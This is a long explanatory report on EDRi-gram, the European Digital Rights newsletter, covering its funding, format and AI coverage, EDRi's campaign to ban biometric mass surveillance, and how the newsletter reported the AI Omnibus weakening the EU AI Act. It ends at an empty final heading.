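# EDRi-gram, the newsletter of European Digital Rights

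## What EDRi-gram is and how an issue is made

EDRi-gram is the email newsletter of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of groups that campaign for privacy, free expression and other rights online. EDRi has published it since January 2003, roughly every two weeks with breaks in summer and at New Year, and posts the issues on its website. The newsletter covers law and policy, including European Union (EU) bills, court rulings, police databases and the conduct of large technology companies. EDRi does not claim to be neutral. Its staff lobby on many of the bills the newsletter covers, and its member groups bring some of the court cases.

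### The network and its money

Ten non-profit groups from seven countries founded EDRi in Berlin in June 2002. By the end of 2025, according to EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the network had 47 members, 12 affiliates and 9 observers. The members range from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, to noyb, a group that sues companies over data protection, and include a few American organisations such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). Affiliates can become full members, as two did in 2025. The observers include Amnesty International's technology team and the German section of Reporters Without Borders. The Brussels office has 19 full-time staff and one part-timer. It coordinates lobbying of EU institutions, while national groups do most of the litigation, which is why much of the newsletter's material comes from national courts.

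EDRi's income in 2025 was €2.47 million. Sixteen foundations gave 72% of it, with the largest grants from the Network of European Foundations (€240,000), Aspiration (about €226,000) and Stiftung Mercator (about €193,000). Companies gave 17%. Vodafone Germany paid €250,000, a tenth of the total, followed by Mozilla with about €109,000 and the search engine DuckDuckGo with about €43,000. Membership fees brought in 5%. The newsletter regularly asks its readers for money, but individuals gave only €47,445, or 2%.

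None of the American platform companies that EDRi attacks most often is a donor, but some donors have interests of their own. One donor, a telecoms operator, has a stake in data retention rules, and several of the smaller corporate donors, including the VPN providers NordVPN and Surfshark, sell privacy products.

### Fundamental rights and the AI Act

Most arguments in EDRi-gram start from the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. EDRi's policy adviser Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal explains in *Europe's Cookie Law Is Really a Law About Surveillance* (2026) that what Americans call privacy is two separate rights in EU law. Article 7 of the Charter protects private life, the home and communications, and Article 8 protects personal data. Reading someone's messages and keeping a file on them are therefore different intrusions, and each needs its own justification. The Charter also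 covers free expression and non-discrimination, among other rights.

Governments may limit most of these rights under conditions set by Article 52 of the Charter. The limit must be set out in law, leave the core of the right intact and serve a recognised public aim. It must also be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the aim, and proportionate, meaning that the gain justifies the intrusion. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice applied this test to the Data Retention Directive, which made phone and internet companies store records of who had contacted whom for between six months and two years. Digital Rights Ireland, an EDRi member, had brought the case. The judges accepted the aim of fighting serious crime and found the core of the rights untouched, but they struck the directive down because it covered practically everybody, including people with no link to any crime. In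 much of its writing about newer technologies, EDRi uses the same reasoning to argue that a system that watches everyone to find a few people fails the necessity test, however good its purpose.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, works differently. It sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for:

- A short list of uses is illegal, for example certain kinds of social scoring.
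- High-risk systems, in listed uses such as hiring or policing, must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight.
- Chatbots and some other systems carry a duty of openness, so that people know they are dealing with a machine.
- Everything else stays largely free of new duties.

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate rules. The second tier matters a great deal to EDRi because it covers many of the decisions that can take away a person's job or liberty. Most of the duties in this tier do not apply yet. An amendment from the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's package of changes to EU digital laws, moved them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into products, according to AIG (2026), an advertising-industry group.

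### From numbered digest to opening letter

Maurice Wessling (2003), of the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, emailed the first *EDRi-gram* on 29 January 2003. It was plain text in nine numbered parts. Five were news: the EU's copyright directive, data retention, software patents, a British plan for an identity card, and the blocking of websites in Germany. Recommended reading, an agenda of events and a note about EDRi followed. Sjoera Nas was the editor, and EDRi's members supplied material. Matthew Postgate of the Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British member, wrote the item on the identity card.

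Those items were complete short articles. The one on copyright reported that two of the then 15 member states had put the directive into national law, explained Article 6, which forbids people to get round copy protection, and linked to the directive's text. The newsletter took sides in 2003 too; one headline read "New patent law on software threatens innovation". The item on data retention was sympathetic to members of the European Parliament who opposed it, but it also reported that nearly all governments favoured common EU rules, named the three that were against or hesitant, and linked to their answers.

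According to *Eight years of EDRi-gram* (Manolea, 2010), Nas started the newsletter and edited it for three years. Bogdan Manolea, who was editor by 2010, thanked more than 5,800 subscribers that year. That figure is now 16 years old, and it is unclear how many people read the newsletter today.

By its fifteenth anniversary in January 2018, EDRi-gram had run to 363 editions (EDRi, 2018), or about 24 a year. In the first issue, EDRi had promised one every two weeks, or 26 a year. The pace has slowed since. EDRi's archive page still includes the words "twice a month", but it lists 17 issues for 2024, and EDRi's listings show about as many for 2025. For the issue of 29 October 2026, EDRi used "regular newsletter" instead of the older "bi-weekly".

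The form changed along with the pace. In 2022 an issue opened with two or three sentences, or sometimes just a quotation. By January 2025 the opening had grown into a chatty letter, in which EDRi greeted the prospect of new proposals on data retention with "Ugh" and offered its "more masochistically inclined readers" a piece on how Meta and X were falling into line with the new American administration. Meanwhile, the news items shrank to summaries of a few sentences, each with a link to a longer article on EDRi's site. The 2003 emails contained the whole story, but readers now get EDRi's opinion in the email and have to follow links for the facts behind it.

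### The issue of 16 July 2026

The last issue before the 2026 summer break, emailed on 16 July, shows the newsletter's present form. It opens with a letter to "Dear supporters", in which EDRi criticises a Commission expert panel for backing age checks that would keep children under 13 off online services, and complains about a European Parliament vote on the scanning of private messages. EDRi then points readers to two items further down, on data transfers to the United States and on spyware, welcomes a judgment against Apple, and ends by asking for donations.

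Seven summaries follow.

| Subject | Named author | What the linked text is |
|---|---|---|
| EDRi's annual report for 2025 | EDRi | The network's own report |
| End of the French Hadopi law | La Quadrature du Net | A winning party's account of a court case |
| Review of the EU's digital laws | EDRi | Reply to a Commission consultation |
| Digital Omnibus before the summer | EDRi | Update on a bill that EDRi opposes |
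| Pegasus spyware in the European Parliament | EDRi | Joint statement with other groups |
| Reform of Europol, the EU police agency | Protect Not Surveil coalition | Criticism of a bill |
| Data transfers to the United States | EDRi and 36 organisations | Open letter to the Commission |

Each of the seven comes from an organisation involved in the matter. This is the clearest difference between EDRi-gram and a news service, and it follows from how EDRi staffs the newsletter, which has no separate newsroom. The foot of the email names a coordinator, Chiara Miraglia, two editors, Shubham Kaushik and Chiara Casati, and a designer, Tim Colmant. The annual report lists all four as EDRi staff, the first three in communications and campaigns posts.

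After the summaries, the issue lists eight recommendations, more than usual because of the holidays, with labels such as "listen", "read" and "do". Three are by EDRi members (two by the EFF, one by the Italian Hermes Center). The issue also includes five job notices from other organisations, eleven events running to the end of December, and more appeals for money.

The Hadopi item shows how news gets from a member group to a reader. La Quadrature du Net and three other French groups challenged France's surveillance system for catching people who share files illegally. The country's highest administrative court agreed that the system breaches fundamental rights under EU law and told the government to repeal its key provisions. La Quadrature du Net reported the victory, and EDRi republished the article on its site under the group's name, then cut it to three sentences and a link for the newsletter.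 One subscriber, J.C. De Martin, forwarded the whole email to a mailing list at the Polytechnic University of Turin, so even a current subscriber count would miss some readers.

No one from outside the network checks or answers the story at any point on this route. The first two sentences of the summary report the ruling, and the third goes straight to La Quadrature du Net's own demand that the government accept that sharing culture without profit is no crime. A hurried reader could mistake that demand for part of the ruling. EDRi also has financial ties to La Quadrature du Net, which was among the members and partners that shared just over €200,000 in EDRi grants in 2025.

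### How much of it concerns AI

EDRi-gram's headlines are only occasionally about AI. The table gives the number of article summaries in four issues from the year to July 2026.

| Issue | Summaries | AI in the title | Others on the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2025 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 18 February 2026 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 July 2026 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 July 2026 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 3 | 5 |

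Twelve percent of the summaries mention AI, and about a third either mention it or cover the Digital Omnibus. The second figure slightly overstates the coverage of AI, because part of that package concerns cookies and data protection and has little to do with AI. The AI item in the issue of 27 November 2025 is about the badly paid workers whose labour goes into AI systems. The two in the issue of 1 July 2026 cover the deal to amend the AI Act and the difficulty of tracing the billions the EU spends on AI.

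The sample is only four issues, two of them from the same month. Counting titles also misses a good deal of the material on AI. The Europol summary includes a warning about automated surveillance, and an item in the issue of 18 February 2026 covers a Romanian study of how recommender algorithms spread political content during an election, but AI is in neither headline. AI comes up more often in the opening letters, in three of the four issues, nearly always in connection with the AI Act. It also comes up more often in the recommendations, where five of 20 are about AI or the companies that profit from it, and most of these are critical. Most of the newsletter still covers older disputes over data retention, spyware, encryption and the duties of platforms, and AI usually appears where it is relevant to one of them.

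### What the form does well and what it leaves out

One advantage of EDRi-gram is its speed. The issue of 13 November 2025 reported, based on leaked drafts, that the Digital Omnibus would arrive the following week and would weaken data protection and the AI Act. The Commission published it on 19 November. Six days is enough time for a small organisation to write to its representatives before positions are settled.

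EDRi-gram also covers national cases well. The February 2026 issue reported that a Czech ministry had apologised to a journalist for the blanket collection of mobile phone data, after the country's Supreme Court found that the practice broke EU law. Few people outside the Czech Republic would come across that story, and it is directly relevant to the data retention plans the Commission is now preparing. The links are useful too, though less so than in 2003. Some in the July letter lead to outside material, such as the forensic report on the Pegasus infection, but the summaries link to EDRi's own pages first.

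The gaps are easiest to see in the same July letter. EDRi writes that Parliament "was bullied – by its own President" into a third vote on message scanning, and that the law passed on "procedural technicalities" although most members voted against it. The letter gives no vote count and doesn't explain how the procedure allowed this. It also leaves out supporters' argument that scanning helps to find abused children. It describes the expert panel's advice on age checks as disappointing but doesn't give the panel's reasons. In its summary on the Digital Omnibus, EDRi condemns the package for weak evidence and a rushed process without citing any article of the laws the package would change.

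## The campaign to ban biometric surveillance

EDRi has campaigned since 2020 for the EU to outlaw facial recognition in public places. It made the demand while the EU was writing the AI Act, so readers can compare what EDRi asked for with what became law.

### How the technology works

The AI Act's name for the technology is remote biometric identification, which covers recognition by face, gait or any other bodily trait. In EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023), a guide for lawmakers, the network contrasts it with unlocking a phone. A phone compares one face with one stored record because its owner wants it to. A police camera in a station compares every passing face with a list that somebody else has drawn up:

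1. The camera films people walking past, and software finds each face in the picture.
2. The software turns the face into a template, a set of numbers describing its features.
3. It compares the template with those on a watchlist, for example of wanted suspects, and scores the likeness.
4. If the score passes a set threshold, the system sends an alert, and an officer decides whether to stop the person.

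The score is only a probability. A lower threshold catches more of the people on the list but also flags more people who merely resemble them.

Everybody in view goes through the first three steps, even when the police are looking for one person. "Remote" refers more to people's lack of choice about being scanned than to distance. In EDRi's airport example, ceiling cameras that flag everyone who has not enrolled are remote, but a kiosk that recognises a traveller who enrolled at home is not, because it scans only the person standing at it.

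Police can run the comparison live or on recordings. Live use lets them stop someone on the spot. Under recital 17 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, near-live footage counts as live, so police cannot escape the rules with a minor delay. The Act uses "post" for searches made after a significant delay, typically of CCTV recordings. EDRi thinks these can be worse than live searches, since they let police reconstruct where a person went and whom they met over months or years.

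### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station in a day and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The software recognises 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It sends 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only 15% of its alerts are right, although it classified 99.9% of the faces correctly. If the rate of false alerts falls to one in 10,000, there are ten false alerts and nearly two thirds of all alerts are right. But if only two people in the crowd are on the watchlist, the share at that lower rate drops back to about 15%.

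A 2023 Irish Times column on plans for the Irish police, *Rush to give Garda facial recognition technology is ill judged*, applied similar arithmetic to Dublin Airport. The columnist expected the software, at its default setting, to produce over 4,600 false matches a year among 28.1 million passengers. That is about one passenger in 6,100, a much lower rate than in the first example above, but it would still affect nearly 400 people a month.

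These sums help interpret a figure in EDRi's guide for activists, *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024). EDRi writes that live systems piloted in London were accurate only about 19% of the time, but gives no date for the pilots. The figure is most likely the share of alerts that were correct. A reader could easily take it to mean that the software misread four faces in five, which would be a far worse system.

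The legal scholar Gikay (2022) describes a Black man in New Jersey who spent eleven days in jail after facial recognition wrongly linked him to a shoplifting case. The police had not used a live system, so a false match can do serious harm even without real-time cameras.

### The objection to a system that works

EDRi argues for a ban regardless of how accurate the technology is. In EDRi's *Facial recognition and fundamental rights 101*, Ella Jakubowska, then an intern at the network, wrote that a system for spotting terrorists at an airport could count as 99% accurate without finding a single one, because almost nobody at an airport is a terrorist. Yet she held that accuracy was "not the crux" of the matter. A few months later, in *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020), Jakubowska and Diego Naranjo, then EDRi's head of policy, wrote of such surveillance that "if it is 100% accurate, it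 can be even worse".

Jakubowska and Naranjo argue that police normally need a reason to suspect someone before watching them, but a watchlist camera checks everybody to find the suspect. Passers-by can avoid the check only by staying away from the street or station. People who expect the state to identify them start to avoid protests and meetings, which EDRi often calls a "chilling effect". Jakubowska and Naranjo cite a 1983 judgment of the German Constitutional Court on the national census, which reasoned that people may stay away from a meeting if they assume officials record who attends. Better software gives people more cause to worry and makes it easier to single out groups that the police already watch closely, such as migrants.

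By May 2020 at least 15 European countries had tried such technology in public spaces, according to the same paper. EDRi's *Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020) reports, for example, that Belgian police checked all visitors to Brussels airport against a watchlist in 2019, and that the Italian town of Como installed a system to detect "loitering" in an area that included a park where migrants had been stranded.

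The chilling effect is plausible, but the 1983 judgment relies on reasoning about how people would behave and has no data on how many stay at home. EDRi's usual comparison with data retention is also imperfect, since a watchlist system can delete a face that matches nobody within moments. EDRi replies that people feel watched even if the operator later discards the data. Its warning about "function creep" seems stronger, because once a city has the cameras, it can easily add names to the watchlist without passers-by knowing.

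### Reclaim Your Face

The Reclaim Your Face coalition began in November 2020 with 12 groups, according to EDRi's *ReclaimYourFace activates the public and civil society to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2021). Members challenged particular cameras in their own countries while the coalition prepared a European Citizens' Initiative, the EU's official form of petition. An initiative needs a million signatures, with a minimum number in each of at least seven countries. The Commission must then respond, but it does not have to propose a law.

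The European Commission registered the initiative on 7 January 2021. EDRi counted registration itself as a success, because many politicians and analysts had said that such a ban lay outside the EU's powers. The Commission's notice, *New initiative ban biometric mass surveillance practices registered* (2021), describes a request for a law to end "indiscriminate and arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometric data" that can lead to mass surveillance. The initiative was aimed at companies as well as the police. Signing opened on 17 February, when the coalition had 39 member organisations, according to EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together* (2021). In *Who, What, Why?*, EDRi addressed the "avid EDRi-gram reader" who knew about the initiative but had not yet signed.

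The initiative closed on 1 August 2022 with almost 80,000 signatures, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), or 78,000, according to the European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *Shades of success* (2025). That is about 8% of the million needed. Almost 30,000 came from Germany. The organisers had expected to have a year to collect signatures, and got about five months more because of the pandemic. When the initiative closed, the coalition had 76 organisations with, by its own count, over half a million supporters, so most of its supporters did not sign. The coalition had refused to buy targeted advertising on social media, and it pointed out that all six initiatives that had ever reached a million signatures had used it.

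Naranjo, one of the organisers, nevertheless told the Forum that the campaign had changed policy and had influenced the AI Act before the Commission proposed it. He is not a neutral judge, but *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a scholarly chapter, gives his claim some support. It credits EDRi and similar groups with an important role in protecting rights during the drafting. It also credits official bodies, including the EU's data protection authorities, which themselves called for a ban in June 2021. Each one's contribution is impossible to separate from the others'.

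The campaign's national results are easier to trace. The Greek group Homo Digitalis filed a complaint against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, and in July 2022 the Greek regulator fined the company €20 million. Italy's regulator had imposed the same fine that March, also after complaints from coalition members. In Portugal, the government's bill on video surveillance and facial recognition was withdrawn after local campaigners and EDRi lobbied against it, although other pressures may have mattered.

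### From the 2021 proposal to Article 5

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have banned four practices, including live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions. Slides on the proposal from the Council of the EU describe the list as "deliberately narrow", so as not to hinder innovation. EDRi objected that the ban did not cover later searches, or any use by shops, councils or others outside law enforcement. It also feared that the exceptions would become a "blueprint" for surveillance. Access Now (2022), another digital rights group, then helped lead work on four papers about how the Act should treat biometric technology, and EDRi offered lawmakers draft amendments that allowed no exceptions.

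The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament had to agree on the law, but they took different positions on the ban. In December 2022 ministers in the Council adopted a position that would weaken it. Germany dissented, and Austria reportedly did too. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for a full ban on live use, as the trade publication Biometric Update reported in *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. The Parliament's position also included bans on emotion recognition and predictive policing.

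Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final text in a trilogue. On 23 October 2023, the day before one of the sessions, EDRi, Amnesty International and ten other groups wrote to Parliament's two lead negotiators. Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023) urged them to defend Parliament's bans and to reject a blanket exemption for national security. By 8 December the tone was sharper. EDRi's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), signed by 70 organisations and 34 experts, accused member states of "extremist demands" for police powers. The signatories listed what governments wanted but not why they wanted it. The deal that followed dropped Parliament's full ban.

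Under Article 5(1)(h) of the final Act, police may identify people live in publicly accessible places only where this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. INNOQ, a software consultancy, summarises all three, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Article 5*, gives the legal wording of the last two:

- a targeted search for victims of abduction or trafficking, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, whether present or foreseeable;
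- finding or identifying a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must first pass a law that allows such use, and it may allow only some of the exceptions or none. The police then need a court or an administrative authority to authorise each use. In an urgent case they can start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results, according to recital 35 in the copy published by DATUREX. A match alone may not be the basis for a decision that harms a person.

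| Subject | What campaigners asked for | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police | Ban without exceptions | Ban with three exceptions |
| Live identification by shops, councils and others | Ban | No ban in the Act; data protection law applies |
| Later searches of recordings | Ban | Legal as a high-risk use, with conditions |
| Emotion recognition | Ban | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
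| Predictive policing | Ban | Ban limited to predictions from profiling |
| Migration | Same protection at borders as elsewhere | Borders and migration detention centres are outside the ban on live identification |
| National security | No blanket exemption | Systems used only for national security are outside the Act |

EDRi's 2024 guide contradicts itself on live identification by private companies and other authorities (the second row). In the summary, EDRi tells activists that the Act already prohibits this, but later it writes that the Act does not. The later statement is correct. Recital 39 (also available from DATUREX) leaves such uses to data protection law, under which national regulators have already prohibited some of them.

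Later searches are legal only under strict conditions. Article 26(10), which Springlex reproduces, requires police to seek authorisation when they search for a suspect, either beforehand or without undue delay. The same provision, continued in myctrl.tools' *Article 26(10)*, bans untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of one or a missing person. Recital 95, in another extract from DATUREX, adds that police must not use later searches to get round the limits on live use. But these conditions are part of the postponed rules for high-risk systems.

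EDRi called the Act "largely disappointing". That is fair for live biometric surveillance by police, where the result is much closer to the Commission's first draft than to Parliament's vote. The campaigners gained more elsewhere, as the number of banned practices rose from four to eight. The new bans include one on the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, for which Clearview is notorious.

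### The case for exceptions

The governments' case is clearest in an emergency. If someone has abducted a child and the police have a photograph, cameras at stations could check more faces in an hour than officers could in a day. The same applies to a suspect who police believe is on the way to carry out an attack. A ban without exceptions would forbid live identification even when it met the Charter's test of necessity and proportionality. Supporters can also point to the safeguards, which include a requirement that police weigh, before each use, the harm they expect without the system against its effect on the rights of everyone concerned.

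EDRi answers that the search is never really targeted, because the cameras scan everyone to find the child. It cites the Italian data protection authority, which reached the same conclusion about public spaces. EDRi also considers the exceptions too wide, because a "foreseeable" attack leaves room for speculation and the list of crimes runs from terrorism and murder to sabotage and environmental crime. It adds that police have other methods, and that any exception gives them a reason to install the equipment. In the 2023 guide, EDRi compared exceptions to drilling a hole in a bucket, "no matter how small the hole".

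The objection is most convincing against permanent networks of cameras. It is weaker against a mobile camera that police use for a few hours to look for one missing child. EDRi comes close to recognising this difference in its activist guide, where it argues that the exception for specific threats cannot justify permanent infrastructure. If live identification rarely finds people whom ordinary police work would have missed, even a brief scan of thousands of people is hard to call necessary.

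Governments also disagreed with one another. Before the final vote, Austria stated that the exceptions were "too far-reaching" and did not match its understanding of proportionality.

### Guidelines, Hungary and Europol

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on them two days later. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. The guidelines still narrow the exemption for national security. A company that sells the same identification system to police and intelligence services must comply with the Act. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police illegally using mobile cameras with facial recognition in a shopping mall to look for wanted people.

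National authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. By early 2026 none had announced any action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Responsibility for enforcement is also scattered, as in Ireland, where a bill divides it among several regulators, including the central bank and the data protection commission.

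Hungary was the first serious test. A law of March 2025 lets the authorities ban Pride marches on the ground that they expose minors to homosexuality. People who attend a banned march can be fined up to €500, and police may use facial recognition on suspects in all petty offences, including this one, as the legal journal eucrim reports in *Hungary*. Because the offence falls far below the four-year threshold in Article 5, AlgorithmWatch, a German research and campaign group, argued that live identification at Budapest Pride would break EU law. Hungary's minister for EU affairs, János Bóka, denied that there was a Pride ban. A Commission spokesperson said that whether this was legal under the AI Act depended on whether the police used facial recognition live or on recordings, as Biometric Update reported in *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

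That reply shows the gap EDRi had complained about since 2021. The ban on live biometric identification probably does not cover police who film a march and search the faces a week later. The Act's conditions for later searches do not apply yet, although data protection law and the Charter do. The prospect of a fine afterwards deters people from joining a march as much as the presence of police does.

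In September 2025 three civil liberties groups asked the Commission to open infringement proceedings against Hungary, according to ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025). The request followed a police ban on the Pride march in Pécs. Hungary's highest court upheld the ban, but people marched anyway, according to EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary*. The Court of Justice has since ruled against Hungary in an infringement case and found a breach of data protection law, as ILGA-Europe reports in *Infringement ruling tests whether Magyar will Put pro-EU commitments into practice*. That appears to be an older case about restrictions on LGBTI content, which the Commission started before Hungary extended facial recognition to petty offences. If so, the ruling leaves open whether Hungary has breached the AI Act.

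EDRi-gram has also followed plans to give Europol more power. Its issue of 5 March 2025 carried a call to reject the reform then under discussion, more than a year before the Protect Not Surveil coalition criticised the 2026 bill. If the new reform leads to larger shared databases of faces, false alerts will be a concern there too, because the more faces a database holds, the more likely a stranger is to resemble one of them.

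## How it covered the weakening of the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including the conditions on searching recorded footage for a face, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A law postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a client alert from the law firm White & Case.

That law, the AI Omnibus, began as one half of the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. The EU is still negotiating the other half, the Data Omnibus, which would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and the ePrivacy rules on cookies and confidential communications. EDRi opposed the package before the Commission published it, so EDRi-gram's coverage runs from the first rumours to the final law.

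### Before the proposal

On 9 July 2025 EDRi, 42 other organisations and nine individual experts wrote to three European commissioners. Their *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) opposed a "stop the clock" pause, which the Polish government had suggested while chairing the Council. Parts of industry wanted the pause because the technical standards were late. A company that follows the standards can presume that it complies with the Act. Without them, it has to work out for itself what the Act's general terms mean, such as what counts as adequate human oversight.

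The signatories replied that industry was mainly responsible for the delay to the standards. They cited a report on companies' influence over the standards, but gave no evidence that companies had slowed the work. A day later, EDRi (2025) summarised the letter for newsletter readers and correctly reported that it had 52 signatories. The summary did not mention that the standards were late, which was the other side's main argument.

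In the issue of 13 November, EDRi wrote that the coming package "could mark" the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history, unless the Commission changed course. Two weeks later, after the proposals came out, EDRi repeated the claim without "could" and added that the Commission was using "non-democratic mechanisms". Such rollbacks are hard to rank, and the Data Retention Directive, which the Court of Justice struck down in 2014, would also be a strong candidate for the biggest.

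The second phrase is wrong if taken literally, because the AI Omnibus went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, with votes in Parliament and among governments. EDRi had a better complaint, which was that the Commission prepared the bill without an impact assessment, the study of costs and effects that normally comes with a major proposal. The cover of the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) lists only a staff working document, which is the source of the most memorable number in EDRi-gram's coverage.

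### Article 49(2) and the €100

Under Article 6(3), a company can exempt its program from the high-risk duties if it judges that the program poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A company selling a program that only sorts job applications by department could claim this exemption, even though hiring is a high-risk use. Nobody has to approve the judgement beforehand, but systems that profile people cannot be exempted.

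The company must also document its assessment and show it to the authorities on request, and Article 49(2) requires it to register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed to keep the documentation requirement and delete the registration requirement.

In the issue of 18 February 2026, EDRi told readers that the deletion would let providers "dodge registration of high-risk systems" by declaring them not high-risk, all for an estimated saving of €100 per company. "Name a worse trade," it added. EDRi took the figure from an open letter it had signed, Access Now's *A call to EU legislators*, which quotes the Commission's staff working document. Commission staff reasoned that a provider already has the information and needs on average no more than 2.5 working hours to enter it, which they costed at €100, or €40 an hour.

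So the figure is genuine, and it comes from the side that wanted the change. It also looks tiny beside the savings promised for the whole package, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts at €5 billion by 2029. If 10,000 companies used the exemption, they would save €1 million in total, or 0.02% of that sum.

The rest of the item is less precise. A reader could easily conclude that the Omnibus introduced self-exemption, which has been in the Act since 2024. EDRi also left out the duty to document the assessment. It wrote that it had joined "60 other civil society organisations", but the published letter's 60 signatories are 52 organisations, including EDRi, and eight individuals.

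The Commission argued that these systems are by definition not dangerous and that authorities could still ask for the paperwork. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by EDRi and eight other groups, points out that authorities can ask only about systems they know exist. This objection seems decisive. In January, the EU's data protection authorities had similarly advised against the deletion because it would weaken accountability and tempt providers to misuse the exemption.

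The European Parliament and the Council of the EU kept the registration. Their final law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls it "crucial" for public accountability but deletes two items from the public entry: the summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk, and the list of countries where the system is on sale. The entry must still name the legal condition the provider relies on, so in the example above the public would learn that the company claims a "narrow procedural task" but not why it thinks so.

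The second deletion is more damaging than it seems because, without the list of countries, nobody can use the public entries alone to find large differences between countries. Access Now's letter had given the hypothetical example of one country with 3,000 exemptions and another with six, a gap that would suggest someone was misreading the law.

### A call to reject a law that had already passed

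In the issue of 1 April 2026, EDRi (2026) complained that Parliament had voted on its position and opened the trilogue on the same day. It joked that lawmakers seemed to hope nobody would notice if they went fast enough. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, while the Omnibus took less than eight months. EDRi did not mention a reason for the hurry. If the amendment had come after 2 August, companies would have faced the full duties for a while and then seen them suspended.

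Two weeks later, 41 organisations and experts asked the EU institutions to reject the bill. The date is slightly puzzling, because EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 15 April, called the trilogue "imminent" although the newsletter had reported its start in March. Perhaps the first meeting settled little. The letter, also available as Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, is fairer than the newsletter. The signatories were glad that both Parliament and the Council wanted to restore the registration, but objected to the missing information.

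Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, describes it as a mix of "pragmatic timeline extensions", simplification and a few changes of substance. *AI Omnibus* (2026), published four days later by ECNL, a group that works closely with EDRi, says that "luckily, some of the most dangerous changes were rejected", but still condemns the result.

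Parliament approved the AI Omnibus on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. On 1 July, EDRi still told newsletter readers that lawmakers were "pushing ahead" with it, called it "a proposal", and linked to an article urging Parliament and the Council to reject it. This is the most serious factual error in the coverage, and anyone who acted on that advice would have been lobbying against a law that had already passed. EDRi's next issue, on 16 July, correctly described the law as adopted.

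The linked article, EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), acknowledges that "one of the worst Commission proposals was stopped", referring to the proposal to end registration. Neither July email mentions this, so a subscriber who read about the €100 in February and relied on those emails for the outcome would not have learned that the campaign had largely succeeded.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | After the AI Omnibus |
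|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Systems that providers exempt themselves | Public entry with reasons and countries | Public entry without them |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Companies take measures to support it |
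| Simplified technical paperwork | Small and medium-sized firms | Also "small mid-caps" |
| AI in machinery | AI Act's high-risk duties | Matching duties under machinery law, due by August 2028 |
| Use of sensitive data to detect bias | Providers of high-risk systems | Also their users, and makers and users of other AI |
| Banned practices | Eight | Ten |

EDRi was right that the law delays the main safeguards, although its June paper gives the first delay as 15 months instead of 16. It also warned that companies would rush products out before the new deadline, because systems already on the market are largely exempt. The official text supports this warning more strongly than EDRi's paper suggests. A company that sells even one unit of a recruitment system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems meant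 for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The 2024 Act already had a similar exemption, but the Omnibus gives companies 16 more months to qualify for it.

Small mid-caps are firms too large to count as small or medium-sized businesses but with fewer than 750 employees. They get simpler paperwork and, except for breaches of the bans, lower maximum fines. EDRi objects that a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its software can do, and gives surveillance tools as an example. That objection is reasonable against lighter documentation but weaker against lower fines, because a fine that a large company could easily afford could close a firm of 300 people.

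EDRi calls the change for machinery "a dangerous carve-out". The law requires the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so whether this amounts to a carve-out will depend on what the Commission writes. EDRi worries that machinery law deals with physical injury, while software in a warehouse machine may also set the pace of work and monitor workers.

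### The changes that added protection

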